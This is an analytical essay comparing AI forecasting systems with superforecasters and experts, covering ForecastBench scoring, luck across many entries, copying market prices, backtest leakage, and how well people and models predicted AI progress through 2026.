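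The result is an extrapolation, as Good Judgment says, but the method did well in the institute's simulations, where the true ranking was known. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

Dominus also checked the real data for bias from the mix of questions. Forecasters can improve on the market more easily when its price is near 50% than when it is close to 0% or 100%, so a set with many uncertain questions would make its forecasters look better than they are. The superforecasters' set did not have this problem. Correcting for its mix of questions changes their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a negligible improvement.

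The published scale has caused more confusion than the adjustment itself. ForecastBench converts adjusted scores into its Brier Index with the formula

Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*))

Here *C* is the market's average error on all the resolved questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. This gives the superforecasters a score of 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6, down from 80.3 in April. Their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed, but *C* had risen by 37% because the newer questions were harder for the market. Comparisons are therefore valid only between scores from the same date. On market questions, the superforecasters led the best AI entry by 80.3 to 75.8 in April and trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6 in August.

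### Many entries and one top place

If 500 equally skilled people enter a tournament, the winner will have been lucky, and their score will overstate their skill. ForecastBench had 527 entries with enough resolved market questions for Dominus to test, but only one superforecaster median.

There is some evidence that luck has made models look as good as top human forecasters. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators took this as proof of parity. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, Good Judgment found that only one of the four was still ahead.

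Dominus tested each of the 527 entries against the market price, and about 90 did not do clearly worse. If none of these had a real advantage, about two would still look significantly better than the market by chance. Two did, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017), but neither result remains significant after correcting for 527 tests.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are still worth reporting for the superforecasters and Cassi, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were in the comparison from the start, but less so for Cassi. The institute named Cassi in July because its system was already leading, so a test in August partly reuses the results that made it stand out. A cleaner test would count only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

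Metaculus largely avoids this problem in its team comparison. It chooses the ten bots by their scores on one set of questions and compares them with the Pros on a different set, so luck in the selection doesn't carry over into the result.

### Repeating the market price

GPT-4.5's second place in October 2025 is almost no evidence of its ability to forecast, because its forecasts on market questions stayed very close to the market prices in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between the two. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation was half a percentage point. Staying close to the market price scores well because prediction markets are usually accurate.

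Good Judgment complained in July 2026 that the institute had not checked whether the new leaders were doing the same thing. Dominus did a version of this check in August by calculating the score of a hypothetical entrant that only copies prices (the "copier line" in the analysis's title).

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, no price shown | 51.5 |
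| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the market's price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, even after the correction for multiple tests, so they would have done better to copy its price. When they weren't given the market price, the institute's baseline models did barely better than someone who always says 50%. These models have no search, and many are old, so this result is weak evidence about the best systems. But it suggests that much of a typical model's score on these questions comes from the market price.

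Copying the market price does not fully explain Cassi's score, which is 5.7 points above the line for the price in the prompt and 4.3 above the line for the price on the due date. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters is therefore reasonably fair, but it measures how much each can improve on a market. Because entrants receive a market price with each of these questions, Cassi's score doesn't show how well its system would do on a question without a market.

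A test by the *Financial Times*, which Good Judgment describes, suggests that the difference can matter. The newspaper compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI system only matched the market, and for one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Federal Reserve did cut rates, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI at one point fell below 90%. But the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and a forecaster who was merely overconfident would also have scored well on that one.

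### Leakage in backtests

The *Financial Times* test was a backtest, meaning the testers already knew the outcomes. Several earlier claims that models had matched the best human forecasters also relied on backtests. Backtests can suffer from leakage, where the model learns the outcome from its training text or a search result before it makes its forecast.

Metaculus reviewed these claims and found none conclusive. In one, a system built by Phan and colleagues scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). Before Platt scaling, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, whose forecasts did not receive the same correction. Danny Halawi then reported that the result did not hold up on other questions. Because Google dates articles unreliably, the system may also have been given articles that revealed some outcomes.

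Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster is a stronger case. It scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median (lower is better). Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results, which could account for much of that small lead. If the system had learned the answers to 1.65% of the questions and scored perfectly on those, its average would have improved by about 0.0018, more than half of its lead. The share of questions affected could have been higher, because each forecast uses many search results.

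Asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem of leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a study cited by Metaculus, found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to pretend they did not know the outcome. The reliable solution is to collect forecasts before the event. ForecastBench and FutureEval do this, so leakage can't account for the narrowing gap between models and human forecasters in their results. The *Financial Times* test used models' knowledge cutoffs to limit leakage. Any remaining leakage would have helped the AI system, which still only matched the market.

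### What these questions have in common

Nearly all the evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly. The spring 2026 FutureEval questions all resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Thirty-three of the 2024 superforecasters' market questions were still open two years later, and they may differ from those that resolved early.

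The questions also have clear answers. Metaculus gave its Pros 100 questions in spring and dropped one because it was too ambiguous to resolve clearly. ForecastBench accepts only yes-or-no questions, and even its market questions can be answered with little more than a database lookup. Good Judgment's examples are whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

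Skill on such questions may not carry over to other kinds. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. They have probably improved since then, but experts who spoke to Alexander thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

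Few of the questions are about AI progress. AI was one of 17 subject categories in the spring tournament, alongside sports, elections and space. One of the AI questions was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. It resolved Yes, but the answer depended on a decision by officials, not on how capable the company's models had become.

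## How well people have predicted AI progress

Superforecasters built their reputation mostly on geopolitics, and their record on AI is much weaker. Since 2022, they and most other forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. A model could therefore match superforecasters on AI questions and still be badly wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The two groups still disagreed about the dangers of AI when it ended. They also forecast nearer events, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. Three were language models' scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions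 from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
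| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The size of their lead depends on the scoring rule. On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores would be 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both very poor. On the logarithmic scale that Metaculus uses for its team comparisons, the superforecasters would trail by 132 points, because the experts gave the outcome almost four times as much probability. The four results are also not independent. They are closer to one large surprise than to four, because language models improved faster than expected, which raised the models' scores on all four questions together.

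Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because the experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their lead on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

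Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so a forecaster who expects little change does well on them. The same expectation makes forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate. Combining forecasts helped a lot, as it usually does, but even the participants' median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

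The institute could not determine, as it had hoped to, whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust, because the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. People who were very worried about extinction had predicted near-term events about as well as those who hardly worried.

### Newer forecasts and their outcomes

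LEAP has surveyed its panelists about AI roughly once a month since June 2025. For quantities such as test scores, panelists give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles. Most of these questions run to the end of 2026 or later, but AI has already passed several of the forecast values. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with 18 months of results. Todd is a writer and LEAP panelist who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

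Todd also uses a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the 2023 round of the same survey series.

| Subject | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | By 2030: experts 75%, public 50% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
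| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Nov–Dec 2025 | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% just after the survey closed |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Apr–May 2026 | By the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025–26 | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
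| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | December 2024 | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps with a Millennium Prize Problem | Aug–Sep 2025 | Experts: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Proof in September 2026, prize still to come |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days to solve. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of experts expected AI to score 90% on it by 2030, and AI did so about four years early. Traders were doubtful even when they could see most of the progress. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* lists trades from May 2026 at 20 to 23 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes, although the trades listed were worth about $10 at most.

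The evidence that experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, is weaker than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, solving 5 of 15 problems. According to a note under the post, earlier models had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Still, Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, and the experts had expected 14% by the end of 2026.

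METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete with a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The record time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, while the survey was still open, and the record rose to 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress that the panel expected to take more than seven months happened within three weeks.

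One apparent underestimate may be due to an error in the data. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. But the panelists had seen a starting value of 2%, which the researchers who measured it later revised to about 4.1%. The panelists therefore expected the share to double, but if the 5.7% uses the revised method, the share grew by only about 40%.

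Checking forecasts early also biases the results, because underestimates can be identified sooner than overestimates. If someone predicts revenue of $90 billion by December, revenue could pass that figure in July, but nobody can tell whether the forecast was too high until December. Todd's own median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high but can't be counted as a miss yet. This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, where AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030, but it is a reason to expect a few overestimates when the 2026 questions close.

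### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The largest miss in the table is the AI researchers' median date of about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, generated by an internal AI system, that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result on the same day, September 8.

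LEAP's panelists had been more optimistic a year before the proof, but they disagreed widely. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) shows that a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with low forecasts often cited the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many also doubted that language models could produce the new ideas such problems need. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The proof came from OpenAI, 20 months after his remark, but the remark was still a much better guide than the base rate.

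Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who read the prize rules carefully, called that remark the biggest factor in his forecast. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the panel's median. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027 and now calls that estimate "woefully off".

Under LEAP's rules, though, 7% may score very well. The 2027 version will resolve No despite the proof, because of the two-year wait before the prize. A Yes is possible by 2030, but the only previous award took more than seven years. LEAP's low probabilities for 2027 were partly forecasts of what a prize committee would do, so they are weak evidence of how well the panel understood AI. The prize rules don't explain the researchers' forecast of 2054 if, as Todd describes it, their question was about when AI would solve the problem.

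### A survey that came close

Not every group underestimated how fast AI would progress. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the 421 respondents' median predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
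| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five medians were nearly exact, and one was too high. The clearest error was on Cybench. Some respondents argued that the benchmark was hard but didn't work out what its past trend implied. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because good results in hacking competitions might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

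The same people did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Their Brier score on these questions was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are very little evidence.

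An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The recent revenue figures don't fit that pattern.

The AI Digest forecasters did much better on benchmarks than LEAP's, partly because their forecasts covered one year, while LEAP's FrontierMath forecast covered about five. If something triples every year and a forecaster expects it to double, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 7.6 after five.

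The two groups of forecasters also differed. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter. Of its respondents, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. LEAP chose established scientists, economists and policy researchers. The different forecast horizons can't explain the whole gap on FrontierMath. AI Digest's median forecast was a score of 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd forecast only 32% by the end of 2026, and even that was higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts.

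In the AI Digest results, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the XPT, too, no long-term view was associated with better near-term accuracy.

### Which groups did best

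Todd ranks company leaders as the most accurate, though slightly too optimistic. AI experts come second, having expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters and the general public come last. Todd estimates that someone who took the leaders' predictions for the next six months and expected them to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site by AI Forecast Ledger that tracks prominent public predictions, gives a less flattering record of the leaders. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, one came true. The misses include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks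 attention-grabbing claims and grades them as hits or misses, so a prediction that comes true six months late counts as a miss. Amodei's and Altman's results are compatible with Todd's rule of thumb, but Musk's prediction was too early to fit it.

AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, also did well. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue, however, grew faster. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

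The lower half of the ranking is less certain. Todd compares headline numbers without calculating a score for each group, and the groups' forecasts were often almost identical. On the Millennium Prize Problem question for 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among LEAP's experts and 20.5% among its superforecasters. Where the two groups differ, experts usually expect more progress. One exception is AI-discovered drugs, which superforecasters expected to make up 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected only 25%. The best evidence that experts beat superforecasters on AI is still the XPT, whose forecasts date from 2022. Both groups' forecasts are much further from the outcomes than from each other.

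The choice of experts does not seem to be the problem either. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but only 8% of those who answered. When Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving the staff's answers more weight, the main results hardly changed. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave forecasts similar to one another's.

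### Two causes of underestimation

Todd traces the errors to two mistakes, and says that correcting both by the end of 2025 made later forecasts more accurate.

The first was to expect a return to an older trend. AI capabilities had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends. This was a reasonable hedge, since unusually fast growth often slows down, but the faster trend continued. Todd also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further.

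The revenue forecast shows the effect of this mistake. Many of the AI Digest respondents who explained their forecasts expected growth of two to three times a year, but the three companies' revenue grew about 4.8 times, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. The respondents also had an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Their $16 billion forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error, and their low growth forecast explains the rest.

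The second mistake was to misread progress that is steady on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points sees the rise from 2% to 4% as two points and expects 10% to become 12%.

Suppose a benchmark score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months. The table continues that progress in three ways.

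| Months from now | Add 2 points each time | Double each time | Multiply the odds each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 18 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 24 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 30 | 14% | 128% (impossible) | 60% |

After two years, the forecaster who adds points expects 12%, and the one who doubles expects 64%. Doubling can't continue indefinitely because no score can exceed 100%. The last column avoids this by multiplying the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, by 2.04 each time. This produces an S-shaped curve that starts almost like doubling and flattens near the top. Some AI Digest respondents forecast close to 90% on SWE-Bench Verified because they expected scores to stay on the steep part of such a curve, but the final score was 80.9%.

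FrontierMath, a math benchmark, provides a test of two ways to extrapolate scores. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend for another nine months gives 70% if the score gains the same number of points each month, and 91% if the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each month. The actual score was 94%. But OpenAI's o3 had already raised the record to 24% around the start of 2025, and a forecaster who measured the year's progress from there would have predicted 53% with the first method and 55% with the second. Choosing the right scale helps only if the forecaster also has the right rate, and progress in 2026 was much faster than the rate measured from 24%.

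### When AI would beat the superforecasters

Forecasters have begun to raise their expectations for AI. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological impact. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an eight-hour METR time horizon by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Because superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on that question, the XPT's finding that they expect slower progress may be out of date.

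Superforecasters expected AI to beat their score on ForecastBench sooner than experts or the public did. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment discusses the survey in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

Only five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched the superforecasters, but a system has to surpass them to settle the question. One superforecaster on the panel had warned, "The last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard for AI." Another respondent expected that one of the many entries would eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance, which could make all three medians look too late even if AI had no lasting lead.

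## How well models have predicted AI and technology

No published study appears to have given a leading forecasting system and a group of superforecasters the same questions about AI progress and scored both. Nor does anyone seem to have put the LEAP panel's questions to models and compared their answers with the panel's. The nearest evidence comes from smaller tests, in which models predicted scientific advances, experimental results or the success of new products. Models did best when choosing between two options and worst when predicting whether or when something would happen.

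### Scores by topic

The two projects that regularly compare models with top forecasters don't report separate scores for AI questions. For its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compares Pros and bots by question type, such as yes-or-no or numeric, but gives no other breakdown. A separate AI score would be very noisy anyway, since the Pros and bots shared 99 questions across 17 categories, an average of only about six per category.

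ForecastBench has many more questions, but half of them come from data series unrelated to AI progress. Bastani and colleagues list the sources as Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia, two economic databases, and a database of conflict and protest. Some of its market questions concern AI, but they are not separated from the rest.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports results by topic, with 25 questions in each. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, got 68% of the technology questions right and 84% of the geopolitical ones. Its Brier score was 0.12 on geopolitics but 0.25 on technology, no better than giving every question a 50% probability, so it must have been confident on many of the technology questions it got wrong. Including up to ten news snippets with each question improved forecasts on finance and sports but made those on technology worse, which the study attributes to noise and too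 much weight on recent events.

But the 68% comes from 25 questions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 83%, so chance could explain much of the gap between the topics. Lu, who also scored models by category, considered even 32 sports questions too few for a meaningful comparison.

### Predicting advances in AI research

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 1,141 were AI results from popular papers and benchmark records. A model turned each result into up to four tasks for the forecaster: judging whether a method would achieve the result by a certain date, choosing which of four approaches would work, proposing an approach, and predicting the month in which the result would appear.

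For 100 of the AI results, the researchers gave human participants the same packets of earlier evidence as GPT-4o.

| Task | Humans | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen by this date? | 73.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Which of four approaches will work? | 67.0% | 40.0% | 25% |
| When will it appear? (1 is best) | 0.65 | 0.54 | – |

The date score is 1 for the exact month and falls by about 10% with each month of error. A forecaster who was always four months off would score 0.67, and one always six months off would score 0.55.

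This is the closest thing to a direct comparison on AI progress, and the humans did better on all three parts. But they had an advantage because they took part after many of the results had been published, while GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023, before any of the results appeared. The participants were told to skip any they recognized, but someone who follows AI may know that a technique caught on without remembering the paper. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and the participants were not forecasters with a track record.

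A newer model might do better on some of these tasks. In a separate test covering all the sciences, GPT-5.4 answered questions about results from after its training cutoff, using only pages from before the cutoff. It chose the right approach 77% of the time but answered 49% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, no better than guessing.

However, some of the yes-or-no questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct, so the scores near 50% may make models look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers created questions with the answer No by altering a real result, for example by adding a condition that the original paper had not met. They then checked that the paper did not support the altered claim. Someone else may still have achieved the altered result by the deadline, in which case a model that answered Yes was right but was marked wrong.

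The six models averaged 0.481 on predicting when AI advances would happen, compared with 0.272 in biology and 0.198 in chemistry. But they chose the right approach less often in AI (53.4%) than in biology (63.5%).

All six models tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error across all subjects was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. This resembles the human habit of underestimating progress, but it is partly due to the choice of questions, because the collection includes only results that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose ten results seem equally likely to come in early 2026 or early 2027, and half arrive in each year. A forecaster who predicts mid-2026 for all ten is right on average, but will seem to predict several months too late if the test includes only the five that came early.

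### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Wu and colleagues also asked about events that had not yet happened. In April 2026, the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI operates a computer, was 79.6%. They asked the six models when the record would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, and every model had predicted a later date. Neither leakage nor the choice of questions can explain this miss, because the researchers asked before the outcome occurred. However, this is only one event, and no humans answered the same question.

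The models also forecast records on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Without tools, the record stood at 56.8% in April.

| Model | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 64% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 64% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 65% | 68% |

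DeepSeek-R1's forecasts can't all be right, because they have a record falling over time, and a record can only rise or stay the same. GPT-OSS made the same mistake on the version with tools, where its forecast fell from 75% in October 2026 to 73% six months later. A human forecaster who wrote the three numbers side by side would probably have noticed the mistake. Wu and colleagues used these forecasts to compare the models with each other and did not score them.

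### Choosing the stronger system

Language models contain a good deal of information about which AI systems are better than others. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in which programs predict how named AI systems will perform on an unseen benchmark. The entry uses a language model to estimate how often each system will succeed, before the system has answered any questions.

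The simple rule that newer systems are better gets the order right 64% of the time. Language models beat that rule even for systems released after their training cutoff, though they were less accurate on those than on earlier ones. A statistical formula that used only features of the systems' names lost about as much accuracy on the newer systems. These therefore seem to be harder for any method to rank, and the language models' drop in accuracy may not come from missing knowledge.

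Some of this skill may therefore come from reading names. A model whose training data doesn't mention GPT-5.4 can still guess from the name that it beats GPT-5.2. That is useful for comparing two products but not for predicting how good either will be.

### Predicting which research idea will work

Language models have beaten human experts at one task related to forecasting AI progress. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked both to predict which of two competing methods from an AI conference paper, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety rules, had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

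Their system was a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a search engine for papers. It could retrieve only papers from before June 2024, and at least one method in each test pair was newer. The system chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 got 51.9%.

For the human comparison, the researchers chose 45 harder pairs from language research and recruited 25 specialists in that field. Five specialists judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each.

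| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |
| Best specialist on each topic, picked afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Majority of five specialists | 22 | 48.9% |

This margin, which Wen and colleagues call large, is only seven of the 45 pairs. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 5 points in the humans' favor to 36 in the system's. The system is probably better than the majority vote, since it also did well on the full set, but 45 pairs are too few to tell how much better.

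A model could also do well here without understanding the methods. Researchers usually publish a new method because it beat the old ones, so picking the newer idea might often be enough. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Its accuracy also held up when they attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas.

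The cleanest test used 33 pairs from a project whose results had never been online. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each new idea, and the system picked the winner in 21 cases, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Wen and colleagues also report that ordinary models, including o3, did no better than random guessing. This probably understates the models' ability, because each pair was shown twice, in both orders, and a model was marked wrong if its two answers differed. Under that rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. One that gave consistent answers on 80% of pairs and was right on 65% of those would score 52%, about what GPT-4.1 got. Ordinary models may have some ability to predict which ideas work, but their answers may depend too much on the order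 in which the ideas are shown.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that extra training helped. Small models with 8 billion parameters, trained on past results, outperformed leading general models on the same kind of task. An AI company could use such a system to decide which experiments to run first, but not to predict how much the winning idea will improve its next model or whether someone will have a better idea next year.

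### Picking technology ventures

Models beat humans by a wide margin in a 2026 tournament on new technology products. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, 2026) chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training cutoffs, and the forecasts were made before fundraising ended, so no model could have had access to the results.

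Each model compared every project with every other project, in both orders, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The researchers turned these into a ranking and calculated its rank correlation with the money each project eventually raised. The correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. The human forecasters were 346 managers recruited online and three investors with business degrees, who worked under supervision without any technology.

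The humans' rank correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best human. Neither combining models nor combining models with people beat Gemini alone.

With only thirty projects, the correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.87. Gemini was also the best of many models, so its score probably includes some luck, but several models did well, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead. The choice of humans is a bigger weakness, because none of them had a forecasting record and managers who take online surveys are much easier to beat than superforecasters.

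Picking ventures is more like choosing between research ideas than predicting AI progress. Kickstarter has hosted many campaigns, so a model's training data may describe hundreds of similar products and how they fared. A campaign's outcome depends on what buyers like over a few weeks, and the forecasters had everything they needed to compare in front of them. Most importantly, a ranking doesn't measure the overall level, so a forecaster who expected every project to raise half as much as it did could still rank them perfectly. Forecasters who underestimated AI mostly made this kind of mistake by misjudging the speed of the whole field, and this tournament would not have detected it.

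### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem

As an example of forecasters underestimating AI, Alexander wrote in a November 2026 post that top human and AI forecasters that summer had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. On September 8, OpenAI announced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove a second one, the Riemann hypothesis, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

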